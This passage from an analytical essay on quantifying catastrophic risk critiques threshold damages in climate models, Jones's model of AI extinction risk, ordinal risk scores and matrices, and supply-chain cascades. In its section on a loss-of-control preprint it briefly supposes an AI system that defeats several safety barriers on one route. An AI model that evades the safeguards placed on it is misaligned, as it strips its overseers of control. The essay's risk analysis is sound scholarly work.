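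Lowering the threshold increased expected catastrophic damage more than raising the chance of catastrophe per degree did. The average chance per degree rose from 10.33 to 20 percentage points, which by itself multiplies expected catastrophic damage by 1.9. The remaining factor, between about 4 and 5, must come from the lower threshold. The same runs also used a steeper curve for ordinary damage, but that curve does not affect the catastrophic term. In the version without adaptation, catastrophes rose from about 9% of all damage before the changes to about 41% afterwards.

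An input's rank in a sensitivity analysis depends on the range its modeller chose as well as on the model. In Hope's 2006 paper, including discontinuities raised the average cost of emitting a tonne of CO2 by 16%, and the threshold was one of the six inputs most strongly correlated with that cost. In the 2011 paper, which ranks inputs by the effect of raising each one by a standard deviation, the threshold is not among the seven largest influences. Part of the reason is probably that Hope narrowed the threshold's range from 2–8 °C to 2–4 °C. That cut its standard deviation from 1.22 °C to 0.41 °C, so the 2011 test raises the threshold by only a third as much as it would have with the older range.

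The discontinuity still dominates the extreme results in PAGE09. Hope put the average social cost of CO2, the harm done by one more tonne, at about $100, with 90% of runs between roughly $10 and $270. In about 300 of the 10,000 runs, the extra emissions brought a discontinuity forward, for example from 2100 to 2075, and a few of these runs gave costs of up to about $5,000. The 300 runs correspond to the rare years in the example model when a slightly larger hazard crosses the threshold. If they averaged $1,000, they would contribute $30 of the $100 average.

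A later version of the model, PAGE-ICE, shows what happens without this averaging. In *The social cost of carbon dioxide under climate-economy feedbacks and temperature variability*, Kikstra, Waidelich and colleagues (2021) ran it once with every input at its default value, then moved each input by one standard deviation. Lowering the threshold added $618 to the cost of a tonne of CO2, because it triggered the discontinuity. The next largest effect of lowering an input was $105, for the rate at which people discount the future. Raising the threshold by the same amount changed the cost by less than $2.

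The example model behaves the same way if *X* is a known 3.5 instead of a random number. The loss is 103.5 at *T* = 3 and 3.5 at both *T* = 4 and *T* = 5. Anyone who tested only the change from *T* = 4 to *T* = 5 would conclude that the threshold is irrelevant. A Sobol index, the share of an output's variance that one input accounts for, avoids this particular mistake because it uses the whole range of every input.

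### Fixed in money, in output or in well-being

The penalty in PAGE is fixed in that it doesn't depend on the model's other climate damages, but it is a share of GDP, so it grows with the economy. The town's €100 million, by contrast, stays the same however rich the town becomes. A third possibility is a fixed loss of well-being, which is what economists usually mean when they call climate damages additive.

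Weitzman (2010), in *What Is the "Damages Function" for Global Warming*, observed that economists had little basis for choosing one form of damages function over another. He proposed two conditions on attitudes to risk that a measure of well-being should plausibly satisfy when it depends on both temperature and the capacity to produce consumption. He then compared the standard multiplicative form with an additive one and found that the choice matters a good deal for climate policy.

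A small calculation shows why. Let *C* be consumption relative to today's level, and measure well-being as −1/*C*, a standard curve on which each extra unit of consumption is worth less than the one before. Warming adds a damage term *d*:

$$U_{\text{mult}} = -\frac{1 + d}{C}, \qquad U_{\text{add}} = -\frac{1}{C} - d$$

The two are identical at *C* = 1. To compare them at other levels, one can ask what share of their consumption people would give up to be rid of the warming. Setting $-1/(C(1-s))$ equal to each expression and solving for the share *s* gives

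$$s_{\text{mult}} = \frac{d}{1+d}, \qquad s_{\text{add}} = \frac{dC}{1+dC}$$

With *d* = 0.02, the warming lowers people's consumption today by about 2% under either form. The table also includes a fixed monetary loss that starts at the same 2% of consumption.

| Consumption | Fixed sum of money | Multiplicative | Additive in well-being |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Today's level | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
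| 4 times today's | 0.5% | 2.0% | 7.4% |
| 10 times today's | 0.2% | 2.0% | 16.7% |

When people are ten times as rich as today, the value in the last column is about 85 times that in the first. Both columns add a constant, but economic growth makes one constant trivial and the other enormous.

The multiplicative form suits harms that money can repair, such as lost harvests or broken roads, while the additive form suits harms for which more goods are a poor substitute, such as the loss of a coral reef or a child. Someone with ten times the income gains little from the last goods she buys, so she would pay a much larger share of her income to prevent such a loss. A catastrophe probably causes both kinds of harm. We can't determine the proportions from present data, because the two forms give the same results at present incomes and differ only at incomes that nobody has reached yet.

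### How much existential risk Jones's model accepts

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, treats extinction as a loss of this kind in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). He writes the well-being from a year of life with consumption *c* as

$$u(c) = \bar{u} + \frac{c^{\,1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma}$$

where γ sets how strongly the curve bends. (At γ = 1 the second term becomes the logarithm of *c*.) The constant $\bar{u}$ makes no difference to a choice between two ways of spending money, since a living person has it either way. Extinction takes it away, so it works as an additive penalty for dying.

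In the simplest version of the model, people use advanced AI for *t* years and then stop. While they use it, consumption grows by 10% a year and humanity runs a 1% yearly risk of extinction. With growth rate *g* and risk δ, the best *t* is the one that maximises the chance of survival times the well-being of the survivors:

$$e^{-\delta t}\, u\!\left(c_0 e^{gt}\right)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the stopping rule

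$$\frac{u(c)}{c\,u'(c)} = \frac{g}{\delta}$$

The left-hand side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones starts it at 6. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for further growth. With *g* = 10% and δ = 1%, people should stop when it reaches 10.

How long that takes depends almost entirely on γ. With γ = 1, the value of life rises by 4 only when consumption has grown about 55-fold, which takes 40 years. By then, the chance of extinction has reached 33%. With γ = 2, the value of life reaches 10 after consumption has risen by 57%. That takes four and a half years, and the total risk is 4.4%. The same calculation for other starting values gives the risk worth accepting in each case:

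| Value of a year of life at the start | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 years of consumption | 45% | 7.6% | 4.1% |
| 6 | 33% | 4.4% | 2.4% |
| 8 | 18% | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| 10 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The acceptable chance of extinction ranges from zero to almost a half, even though the growth rate and the yearly risk are the same in every cell. The differences therefore don't reflect a disagreement about AI.

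The yearly risk, δ, also has a cut-off. When the value of a year of life starts at 6, using AI is worthwhile only if *g*/δ exceeds 6, which means a yearly risk below 1.67%. With γ = 1, raising the risk from 1% to 1.5% shortens the best period of use from 40 years to less than seven, and at 1.67% the period is zero. Applying the model would require knowing the yearly risk to within a fraction of a percentage point, and no existing estimate is nearly that precise.

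The curvature also limits how much risk growth can justify. With γ = 2 and a starting value of 6, well-being approaches 7 as consumption goes to infinity, so even unlimited wealth would justify at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction. With γ = 1, well-being has no upper limit, so a large enough increase in wealth would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones also considers AI that lowers ordinary mortality, and there people accept much larger risks even when γ is high, because extra years of life add the constant $\bar{u}$, the same term that extinction removes.

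### Does crossing a threshold produce a heavy tail?

In Jones's model, people lose either everything or nothing. In *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a short paper then under peer review, Perrier (2025) tries to derive the whole distribution of losses from the crossing of a threshold. His model has a parameter α that varies at random and might represent the computing power used in training or the intensity of attacks on an AI system. When α is below a critical value $\alpha_c$, the system is safe and the loss *Y* is zero. When α rises above $\alpha_c$, the system jumps to a dangerous state and the loss is large.

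Perrier's theorem concerns the chance of a loss above some large amount *y*. It assumes a function η(*y*), an offset from the threshold, such that

$$P(Y > y) = P(\alpha \ge \alpha_c + \eta(y)), \qquad \eta(y) \to 0 \text{ as } y \to \infty$$

Since the offset shrinks to nothing, he concludes that limiting the chance of a huge loss amounts to limiting the chance of crossing the threshold. He adds that the tail of the losses is close to a Pareto distribution, the power law that described the costs of nuclear accidents.

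Taken literally, the equation can't be right for any loss that is always finite. As *y* grows, the right-hand side approaches the probability of crossing the threshold. If that probability is 5%, the equation implies a 5% chance that the loss exceeds every finite number.

Perrier's main example also contradicts his assumption that larger losses need smaller offsets, where the offset α − $\alpha_c$ is how far α exceeds its threshold. In a fold, the simplest kind of tipping point in catastrophe theory, he has the system's new state grow as the square root of the offset. If the loss is the square of the state, it is proportional to the offset, so a loss 100 times as large needs an offset 100 times as large. Perrier derives this himself a few lines after assuming the opposite. Suppose that α is exponential with mean 1, the threshold is 3, and the loss equals the offset. The chance of crossing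 the threshold is 5%, but the chance of a loss above 5 is 0.03%, about 150 times smaller. This tail is not Pareto, because it falls off exponentially as α does. The losses would follow a power law only if α already did, which Perrier concedes when he asks for "a suitable tail" before fitting a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard curve for extreme events.

His formula for the system, $V(x) = x^3 - \alpha x$, also lacks the safe state and the sudden jump that his argument depends on. If *V* is pictured as a landscape, the system rests at the bottom of a valley, where the slope $3x^2 - \alpha$ is zero. For negative α the slope is never zero, so the safe state he assumes below the threshold does not exist. For positive α there is a valley at $x = \sqrt{\alpha/3}$, which starts at zero and moves away gradually as α increases.

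A version of the Pareto claim does hold. Suppose that the loss becomes infinite as α comes down to the threshold from above, for instance in proportion to $(\alpha - \alpha_c)^{-b}$ with *b* positive. Large losses then occur only when α lands just above the threshold, inside a band whose width shrinks as $y^{-1/b}$. If the density of α is continuous and positive there, the chance of landing in the band is roughly the density times the width:

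$$P(Y > y) \approx f(\alpha_c)\, y^{-1/b}$$

This is a power law, whatever the distribution of α elsewhere. With the same exponential α and *b* = 1, the chance of a loss above 5 is 0.9%, and of a loss above 50, 0.1%. Expected harm is infinite if *b* is 1 or more, so a modeller would have to cap the loss, and the cap would determine the expected harm.

In this case, the worst outcomes occur when the system has barely crossed the threshold, and pushing α further makes them milder. That is hard to believe if α stands for computing power or the strength of an attack. It also differs from Perrier's equation, in which large losses occur everywhere beyond the offset instead of only inside it.

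His practical advice doesn't depend on any of this. If every large loss requires crossing the threshold, a large loss can't be more likely than a crossing, so keeping α away from the threshold is a sound precaution wherever someone can identify and measure α.

### When a sharp trigger is right, and what can replace it

The two-valley landscape $V(x) = x^4/4 - x^2/2 - \alpha x$ does contain the jump that Perrier wanted. The system can rest in the left-hand valley until α reaches about 0.385, when that valley disappears and the system moves from *x* ≈ −0.58 to *x* ≈ 1.15. Raising α a little further hardly changes where it ends up. If harm depends on the distance moved, the loss is close to zero below the threshold and close to a fixed *K* above it. A fixed penalty is therefore a reasonable approximation for this kind of system.

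The best defence of PAGE's discontinuity is that parts of the climate may also change abruptly at a threshold. *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (2021) describes research on ice sheets and ocean currents that change irreversibly once warming passes some point. A smooth damage curve fitted to small temperature changes wouldn't predict such a shift. The town's levee is another example, because it fails abruptly rather than gradually.

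The same paper also describes "tipping cascades", in which crossing one threshold raises the chance of crossing others. For example, meltwater from Greenland makes a collapse of the Atlantic's overturning circulation more likely. Cascades are a problem for a fixed *K* because one crossing can lead to further losses. PAGE09 assumes that only one discontinuity can happen. If a crossing in the example model brought a 30% chance of a second loss of 100, the expected penalty would be 130 instead of 100, and expected harm at *T* = 4 would rise from 2.83 to 3.38.

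A modeller who doubts that the change is sudden usually replaces the threshold with a smooth transition. If the penalty rises linearly from zero at *X* = 3 to its full value at *X* = 5, expected harm is 3.15. A modeller who believes the change is sudden but doesn't know where it happens can instead give *T* a probability distribution. If *T* is equally likely to be anywhere between 3 and 5, expected harm is again 3.15.

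The agreement is exact. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that the threshold lies at or below *x*, then a hazard of size *x* triggers the penalty with probability *F*(*x*), and the expected penalty is

$$K\,E[F(X)]$$

A smooth curve that applies the fraction *F*(*x*) of the penalty has the same expected value as the uncertain threshold, but it makes the full penalty less likely. Under the uncertain threshold, the full penalty applies with probability 2.15%. Under the gradual transition, it applies only when *X* exceeds 5, which has a probability of 0.67%, and lower values in the transition range bring part of the penalty. An analyst therefore has to choose between the models to report the probability of catastrophe, but not to report expected harm. The value of research also differs, because inspecting the levee can narrow the range for *T* but can't turn a gradual transition into a sudden one.

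Either replacement changes the choice between the two policies. At *T* = 4, A saves 0.50 and B saves 0.46. With *T* spread evenly from 3 to 5, B saves 0.54, more than A, although the average threshold is still 4. Thresholds below 4 add more to expected harm than thresholds equally far above 4 remove, because the chance of crossing falls steeply at first and then levels off as *T* rises. Using a single best guess for *T* in this model therefore understates both the expected harm and the case for preventing a crossing.

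A distribution still needs a width, which is harder to defend than a midpoint. If *T* can lie anywhere from 2 to 6, expected harm is 4.32, over 50% higher than the 2.83 for a threshold known to be 4. Hope's first range for PAGE was 2 to 8 °C and his second was 2 to 4 °C, both judgments based on the scientific literature of their time. The second range excludes 5 °C, which the first treated as the most likely value.

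## What is lost when severity scores or harm pathways are added up?

An analyst can add the €100 million for the town's waterworks to the other flood damage because both are amounts of money. Severity scores have no unit, so although a 4 is worse than a 3, the scores don't show how much worse. Analysts add and average them anyway, and the result is easy to mistake for expected harm.

Scores of this kind form an ordinal scale. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, takes the term from the psychologist Stanley Stevens, who sorted scales by the arithmetic they allow. A nominal scale only separates kinds, such as apples and pears. An ordinal scale also puts things in order, like the places in a race. Differences are also meaningful on an interval scale, such as temperature, and both differences and ratios are meaningful on a ratio scale, such as weight or probability.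 An average depends on differences, so it needs at least an interval scale.

A risk that is certain to reach level 3 of a five-level scale has the same average score as a risk with even chances of level 1 and level 5. Level 1 could stand for no loss, level 3 for $10 million and level 5 for $100 billion, which fits the financial bands in the Delphi survey. The expected loss would then be $10 million for the first risk and $50 billion for the second, 5,000 times as much.

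The tie also disappears if someone renumbers the levels:

| Numbers for the five levels | Certain level 3 | Even chances of levels 1 and 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 4 | 8.5 |
| 1, 5, 8, 9, 10 | 8 | 5.5 |

All three rows keep the levels in the same order, and an ordinal scale records only order. The scale therefore gives no reason to prefer one row to another, though each row produces a different ranking.

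It helps to write the average in another way. If $q_k$ is the probability that the harm reaches at least level *k*, then on a scale from 1 to 5

$$\text{mean score} = 1 + q_2 + q_3 + q_4 + q_5$$

Each step up the scale has the same weight. With $100,000 for level 2 and $1 billion for level 4, the expected loss has the same four probabilities but very different weights:

$$\text{expected loss} = \$0.1\text{m}\; q_2 + \$9.9\text{m}\; q_3 + \$990\text{m}\; q_4 + \$99{,}000\text{m}\; q_5$$

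The last step counts about a million times as much as the first. The two formulas are guaranteed to rank two risks the same way only if one risk is at least as likely as the other to reach every severity level. In that case, averaging any set of scores that increases with severity gives the same ranking.

### The Delphi survey's mean severities

Saeri and colleagues rank their 24 risks by mean severity, which is an average of this kind. MIT FutureTech's invented example risk has a 20% probability of negligible harm, 30% of minor harm and 50% of harm at the higher levels, so its mean severity is 2.55. The catastrophic level, at 5%, contributes 0.25 points, or about a tenth of the mean. If the dollar amounts above are used instead of severity scores, the expected loss is about $5.2 billion, and the catastrophic level contributes 97% of it.

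In the survey itself, dangerous capabilities have a 21.5% probability of catastrophe, weapons and cyberattacks 21.0%, and competitive dynamics 16.6%, but all three have a mean severity of 3.49. If every catastrophe cost $100 billion, the expected loss from dangerous capabilities would be about 30% higher than from competitive dynamics. The 95% intervals for these two overlap widely, so a different panel might have narrowed or reversed the gap.

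False information is a clearer case. Its mean severity of 3.44 is barely lower than that of dangerous capabilities, but its probability of catastrophe is 12.8%, about 40% lower. Subtracting 1 and the probability of catastrophe from each mean leaves the sum of the probabilities of reaching each of the three levels below catastrophe. The experts' estimates give a slightly higher sum for false information (2.31) than for dangerous capabilities (2.28). This partly offsets the large difference in the probability of catastrophe, because the mean gives every step in severity the same weight.

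The same problem affects comparisons between the survey's two scenarios. Saeri and colleagues report that pragmatic mitigations lowered mean severity by 0.36 to 0.53 points, with a median of 0.44. A fall of 0.44 could mean that 11 percentage points of probability moved from catastrophic to negligible, saving $11 billion in expected loss, or that 44 points moved from substantial to minor, saving about $4.4 million. For dangerous capabilities, the second possibility can be ruled out because the probability of catastrophe fell by 10 points, but it couldn't be ruled out from the mean alone.

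The paper's introduction cites the international standard ISO 31000, which advises organisations to rank risks by impact weighted by likelihood. The probability of catastrophe is closer to that measure than mean severity is, but it counts all catastrophes equally, even though the top financial level covers losses from $100 billion to more than $10 trillion. If catastrophes from competitive dynamics typically cost ten times as much as those from dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics would have the higher expected loss.

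### An expected severity of 1.85

A preprint posted in June 2026 models the risk that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070. It multiplies severity scores by probabilities and adds the products across scenarios. Its "bowtie" model has six threats on the left that can lead to loss of control, six consequences on the right, and barriers on both sides that may fail. The median probability of losing control is 12.8%.

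Each consequence has a severity score on a scale from 1 to 10. If $m_i$ is the chance that all the barriers against consequence *i* fail once control is lost, and $s_i$ is its score, the preprint defines expected severity as

$$S = P(\text{loss of control}) \times (m_1s_1 + m_2s_2 + \dots + m_6s_6)$$

The result is 1.85. The preprint presents this as the severity to expect if humans do lose control, and concludes that barriers would keep the average outcome low to moderate. But the formula includes the probability of losing control, so the 1.85 also averages in the 87% of cases in which nothing goes wrong. The preprint's own central inputs show what happens without that factor:

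| Consequence | Chance once control is lost | Score | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Infrastructure collapse | 22.5% | 8 | 1.80 |
| Societal and economic breakdown | 27.5% | 7 | 1.93 |
| Resource shortages | 22.5% | 8 | 1.80 |
| Lock-in of non-human values | 39.0% | 9 | 3.51 |
| Human marginalisation or extinction | 22.8% | 10 | 2.28 |
| Cascading global failures | 27.5% | 10 | 2.75 |
| Total | 162% | | 14.06 |

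Multiplying 14.06 by 12.8% gives 1.80, close to the published figure. Once control is lost, "expected severity" is therefore about 14 on a scale that ends at 10. It can exceed 10 because the formula adds the scores of consequences that happen together. On average, 1.6 consequences occur, with an average score of 8.7. The inputs thus imply that losing control would be very bad, the opposite of the preprint's conclusion.

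The severity scores would be a problem even if the probabilities were right. Human marginalisation or extinction scores 10, and a societal breakdown that the preprint calls recoverable scores 7. Preventing the breakdown altogether would lower the total by 1.93, while halving the chance of marginalisation or extinction would lower it by 1.14, so an official who relied on the total would choose to prevent the breakdown.

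### Multiplying scores and adding logarithms

Krisper compares a car that leaks half a litre of oil every week with a plane that leaks 100 litres every half-year. On his four-level scales, the car scores 2 for the size of the leak and 3 for its frequency, and the plane scores 4 and 1. Multiplying the scores gives 6 for the car and 4 for the plane, so the car looks worse. Adding them gives 5 for both. But the plane leaks 200 litres a year, nearly eight times as much as the car. Krisper puts the car's leak at about 100 litres a year, but half a litre a week comes to 26.

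Neither summing nor multiplying scores is justified on an ordinal scale, and the two methods can rank risks differently. A risk with scores of 1 and 5 ranks above one with scores of 2 and 3 when the scores are summed (6 against 5), but below it when they are multiplied (5 against 6). Talbot (2017), in *What's right with risk matrices?*, writes that the two methods lead to the same priorities, which is often but not always true.

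There is one common case in which adding is exactly right. Suppose that each level of likelihood *L* is ten times as likely as the one below it, and each level of harm *H* is ten times as harmful. The scores are then logarithms, apart from a constant *C*, and likelihood times harm equals

$$C \times 10^{L} \times 10^{H} = C \times 10^{L+H}$$

The risk with scores of 1 and 5 then has ten times the expected harm of the one with scores of 2 and 3. Adding the scores ranks the two correctly, at 6 and 5, but multiplying them gives 5 and 6, which reverses the order. ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars, uses roughly this additive method. Engineers rate a hazard's severity, exposure and controllability on three scales that Krisper describes as logarithmic, then add the ratings. Totals of 7 to 10 correspond to safety levels A to D, and lower totals require none of these levels. According to Krisper,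 dropping from D to C halves the development effort, so one borderline rating can decide a large part of a product's cost.

Each step must also represent the same multiple on both scales. In the survey, each level of financial harm is about 100 times the one below it. If each level of likelihood were ten times the one below it, the severity score would have to count double.

An analyst can add the logarithms of likelihood and harm because she wants their product. For separate harms she wants the sum, and adding their logarithms in effect multiplies them. The river town's planner did this in giving a flood 4 for houses, 2 for health and 3 for transport, and a heatwave 1, 5 and 3, for a total of 9 each. If each level is ten times the one below and the three scales are comparable, the flood's harm is 10,000 + 100 + 1,000 = 11,100 units and the heatwave's is 10 + 100,000 + 1,000 = 101,010, about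 nine times as much.

Averaging logarithms over uncertain outcomes fails for the same reason. If each level is exactly 100 times the one below, from $1,000 at level 1 to $100 billion at level 5, a mean severity of 3.49 corresponds to about $95 million. For dangerous capabilities, the 21.5% chance of losing $100 billion alone adds $21.5 billion to the expected loss, over 200 times as much. The average of the logarithms gives the geometric mean, which is below the expected loss whenever the outcome is uncertain. A logarithmic scale is still a good way to collect rough judgments if each level has an amount attached, because the analyst can then convert the answers back into dollars or deaths before adding them.

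### What a risk matrix can rank

A risk matrix is a grid with levels of probability on one side and levels of impact on the other, in which colours from green to red show the priority of each cell. Tony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) examined when the colours can agree with the underlying quantities. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* goes through his argument in detail. Cox puts probability and impact on scales from 0 to 1, defines risk as their product, and asks a matrix to meet three conditions:

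- Weak consistency: every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
- Betweenness: no small increase in probability and impact takes a risk straight from green to red.
- Consistent colouring: cells that contain similar amounts of risk have the same colour, at least for red and green.

The third condition can only hold approximately, because lines of equal risk are curved and the edges of the cells are straight. Cox proves that any matrix that meets these conditions has a green left column and bottom row, and no red in the second column or second row. This leaves only one way to colour a three-by-three or four-by-four matrix with three colours.

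This result can make rare disasters, which belong in the bottom row, look less serious than they are. In a three-by-three matrix with equal divisions, a 30% chance of the worst possible impact is green, although its risk (probability times impact) is 0.30. An event with probability 0.4 and impact 0.4 is yellow, although its risk is only 0.16. Cox's conditions permit this because they only rule out mistakes between red and green.

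The problem comes partly from dividing the scales into equal levels that start at zero. If each level instead covers a tenfold range and the lowest one starts above zero, the cell for the rarest and worst events in a five-by-five matrix holds risks at least 100 times as large as any in the cell for the rarest and mildest events. A matrix can colour that first cell red and still be weakly consistent. The choice between linear and logarithmic levels therefore determines whether rare disasters can get a high priority.

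If probability and impact are independent and evenly spread, choosing between two risks in the same cell of a matrix is no better than tossing a coin, because both have the same colour. Cox also found that a matrix can do worse than a coin when likelier risks tend to have smaller impacts. For example, a two-by-two matrix might divide probability and impact into "low" and "high" at 0.5, and colour a risk green if both are low, yellow if one is high and red if both are high. Suppose every risk's probability is 0.75 minus its impact, and its size is probability times impact. A risk with impact 0.1 and probability 0.65 is yellow and has a size of 0.065, while one with impact 0.35 and probability 0.4 is green and has a size of 0.14. Every yellow risk in this example is smaller than every green one, so the matrix ranks every such pair wrongly. Catastrophic risks often have roughly this pattern,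 because the worst events are usually the rarest.

Cox's results concern the matrix and assume that people place each risk in the right cell. Douglas Hubbard, another prominent critic of scoring and coauthor with Evans of *Problems with scoring methods and ordinal scales in risk assessment* (2010), also writes about the people who assign the scores. Krisper reports that Hubbard and others found that raters tend to avoid the ends of a scale. A rater who picks 4 when she believes the score should be 5 lowers it by only one point, but on the survey's financial scale she divides the loss by about 100. Krisper suggests adding a level beyond the worst one that raters are likely to need.

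### The case for keeping scores

Talbot accepts all of Cox's criticisms but thinks they miss what people use a matrix for. In his view it supports a decision and shouldn't make one. A team with too many risks to examine closely has to start somewhere, and if a risk is in the top ten, it hardly matters whether it is third or fourth. The discussion needed to agree on a score can be worth more than the score. He also insists that the numbers have no meaning beyond rank, and that a matrix needs precise descriptions of each risk and a separate comparison of costs and benefits. (Talbot helped build a commercial platform that produces risk matrices. Krisper's group is developing a quantitative tool of its own.)

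This is a good defence of using scores to sort a long list, as long as somebody checks what the sorting leaves out. Swapping the risks ranked third and fourth does little harm, but a rare catastrophe in a green cell may never be studied closely. Talbot's advice to rate the "worst credible" outcome instead of the worst case makes this more likely. For a wet kitchen floor, he regards death as possible but not very credible and suggests listing it as a separate risk if need be. In a model of catastrophes, the outcomes that seem barely credible may account for most of the expected harm. A team could reduce the chance of missing them by passing every risk that could conceivably reach the highest severity level to the next stage, whatever its total score. It would then estimate the probability and size of the harm from each of these risks before spending money on them.

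His defence doesn't extend to the arithmetic in the preprint. If a score only indicates rank, a sum of scores times probabilities indicates nothing.

### Steps, routes and overlapping risks

Probabilities are on a ratio scale, so adding or multiplying them is at least possible. The right operation depends on how the events are connected. If a harm requires *n* steps that must all succeed, and the steps are independent, its probability is the product

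$$p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

If any one of *n* independent routes is enough, it is 1 minus the chance that all of them fail:

$$1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n)$$

The plain sum $p_1 + \dots + p_n$ is exact only if no two routes can happen together. It is a good approximation when the probabilities are small. For 18 independent routes at 0.1% each, the sum is 1.80% and the exact figure is 1.78%.

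If the steps or routes are not independent, their individual probabilities only set limits on the combined probability. The chance that all the steps succeed can be as high as the probability of the least likely step. The chance that at least one route succeeds is no lower than the probability of the most likely route and no higher than the sum of the routes' probabilities, capped at 100%. For a chain of steps, it is safer to estimate the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones have succeeded. Multiplying those estimates is valid whether or not the steps are independent.

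These limits can be very far apart. Take the 18 risks that reached 10% in the Delphi survey, and suppose that each has exactly 10%:

| How the 18 risks are connected | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
| --- | --- |
| They all happen together or not at all | 10% |
| With 20% probability the world is dangerous, and each risk then has a 50% chance | 20% |
| With 50% probability the world is dangerous, and each risk then has a 20% chance | 49% |
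| They are independent | 85% |
| Plain sum | 180% |

(In the second and third rows, the risks are independent if the world is dangerous, and none occurs otherwise.) The 180% can't be a probability, but 1.8 is the expected number of catastrophes in each of the first four rows.

Saeri and colleagues warn against reading their results as a high probability of at least one catastrophe, partly because they think the outcomes are probably correlated. Some categories also overlap. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". The chance of at least one catastrophe from these two risks is 21.5% if the catastrophes are the same events, 38% if they are independent and 42.5% if they never coincide.

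For each of its six threats, the loss-of-control preprint multiplies the initial probability by the chances that the barriers fail, then adds the six products. Its central inputs give 12.4%, close to the published median. Adding is correct only if the threats are mutually exclusive. Their initial probabilities sum to 89%, but the upper ends of their ranges sum to 128%, which is impossible for mutually exclusive events. The mistake hardly affects the result, because the barriers make each product small. If the six threats are independent, the total is 11.8%.

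The multiplication matters far more because it assumes that barriers fail independently, although the preprint warns that their failures might be correlated. If an AI system that can defeat the strongest barrier on a route also defeats the others, only that barrier's failure chance counts, and the total rises from 12.4% to 38%. The preprint's 90% interval is narrow, from 11.3% to 14.4%, because its simulation draws each input separately, so high and low values largely cancel out. In the preprint's test that moves all six initial threat probabilities together, the result ranges from 8.2% to 17.9%, well beyond that interval.

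### When joint losses exceed the sum

Expected harm is easier to add than the chance of a catastrophe. If each risk causes the same harm whether or not the others occur, total expected harm is the sum of the individual expected harms, even if the risks are strongly correlated. This no longer holds when one event makes another more damaging.

Fialkowski, Havlin and Thurner (2026), in *Catastrophic disruption cascades driven by the nonlinearity of systemic risk*, looked for such combinations in Ecuador's economy. They used 2015 tax records to reconstruct who bought from whom among 86,385 firms. They then simulated the failure of single firms and small groups, and calculated the share of national output lost as shortages and falling demand spread. For each group, they divided the loss from joint failure by the sum of the losses from each firm failing alone, so a ratio of 1 means that the individual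 losses add up to the joint loss.

For the pair of firms with the highest ratio, 257, the separate losses add up to 0.36% of output, but the two firms failing together would reduce output by 94%. The gap arises because a failed supplier is harder to replace when its competitors fail too. In the model, the damage is proportional to the failed supplier's market share divided by the share of the market still working. A firm with 5% of a market is easy to replace, so its main customer loses only about 5% of its supply. If a competitor with 90% of the same market also fails, only 5% of the market still works. That equals the small firm's share, so the customer loses all of its supply. When that customer is one of the few firms on which most of the network depends, the loss spreads through the whole economy.

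Market share alone doesn't show which pairs of firms are dangerous when both fail. In the network around Ecuador's seafood industry, two cargo handlers with 33% and 5% of their market cause a loss of 35% when they fail together, more than five times the sum of their separate losses. The two largest cargo handlers cause a loss of 6.7% together, slightly less than the 7.2% sum of their separate losses. Many other pairs also cause less than the sum, because both failures hit the same customers. A factory that has already lost half of one essential input loses no further output when it loses half of another.

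Among two million randomly chosen pairs, only 0.14% had a ratio above 4. Fialkowski and colleagues estimate that amplification raises the average loss from a pair of failures by 0.71%, assuming that their search found nearly all the extreme pairs. Adding the separate losses is therefore a good approximation when two firms fail by chance. But it could greatly underestimate the loss when an attacker chooses the pair, or when a war or earthquake hits one industry.

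The search for extreme groups also depends on cut-offs, which the researchers tested. They first simulated the failure of large random sets, usually of 500 firms, and kept those whose joint loss was at least three times the sum of the firms' separate losses. They then removed firms one at a time to find those whose removal cut the loss by at least 10%. Raising the first cut-off from three to six still found the most strongly amplified groups but missed some very damaging ones with lower ratios. Losses cannot exceed 100% of output, so a set whose separate losses add up to 20% can never reach a ratio of six. Requiring a 25% or 50% cut instead of 10% changed little, although it missed one strongly amplified pair. Starting with sets of 100 firms instead of 500 made it hard to find the most destructive groups.

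These tests show that the search is fairly robust, but they don't test the cascade model. That model leaves out price changes, inventories and imports, and its firms can't find new suppliers over time. Fialkowski and colleagues therefore describe the losses as an upper bound if the cascades unfold slowly. They expect a more realistic model to still show amplification, though with different numbers.

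A model's structure can also rule out amplification, in which two failures together cause a greater loss than the sum of their separate losses. DebtRank, a widely used model of how losses spread between banks, has no equivalent of replacing a failed supplier, so a second failure cannot make the first one worse by removing the replacement. The joint loss can therefore never exceed the sum, whatever data the analyst puts in.

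## Can past disasters settle where the tail begins?

The hydrologist in the river town fitted a curve to floods above 3 metres and extended it, but a colleague might have started at 3.5 metres. Statisticians call this method peaks over threshold. Statistical tests help to choose the threshold, but for rare disasters they often leave several plausible options.

### Fitting a tail step by step

The analyst picks a tail threshold *u*, discards every event at or below it, and notes what share of all events remains. She then fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the remaining events. It gives the chance that an event already above *u* also exceeds some larger size *x*:

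$$P(X > x \mid X > u) = \left(1 + \frac{\xi\,(x-u)}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

Multiplying this by the share of events above *u* gives the chance *q* that any one event exceeds *x*, even if *x* is far larger than anything on record. The chance of at least one such event among *n* is then $1-(1-q)^n$.

The scale σ stretches the curve, while the shape ξ determines how quickly very large events become rare. If ξ is positive, the far tail is a power law with exponent 1/ξ, the same form used earlier to convert one definition of catastrophe into another. The variance is infinite once ξ reaches 0.5, and the mean is infinite once it reaches 1. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes the exponential $e^{-(x-u)/\sigma}$. If ξ is negative, the largest possible event has size *u* − σ/ξ.

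The generalised Pareto distribution is a natural choice because the tails of many distributions come to resemble it above a high enough threshold. The analyst can't derive that threshold from the theory, and so still has to weigh the distortion from including ordinary events against having too few large ones, as the hydrologist did.

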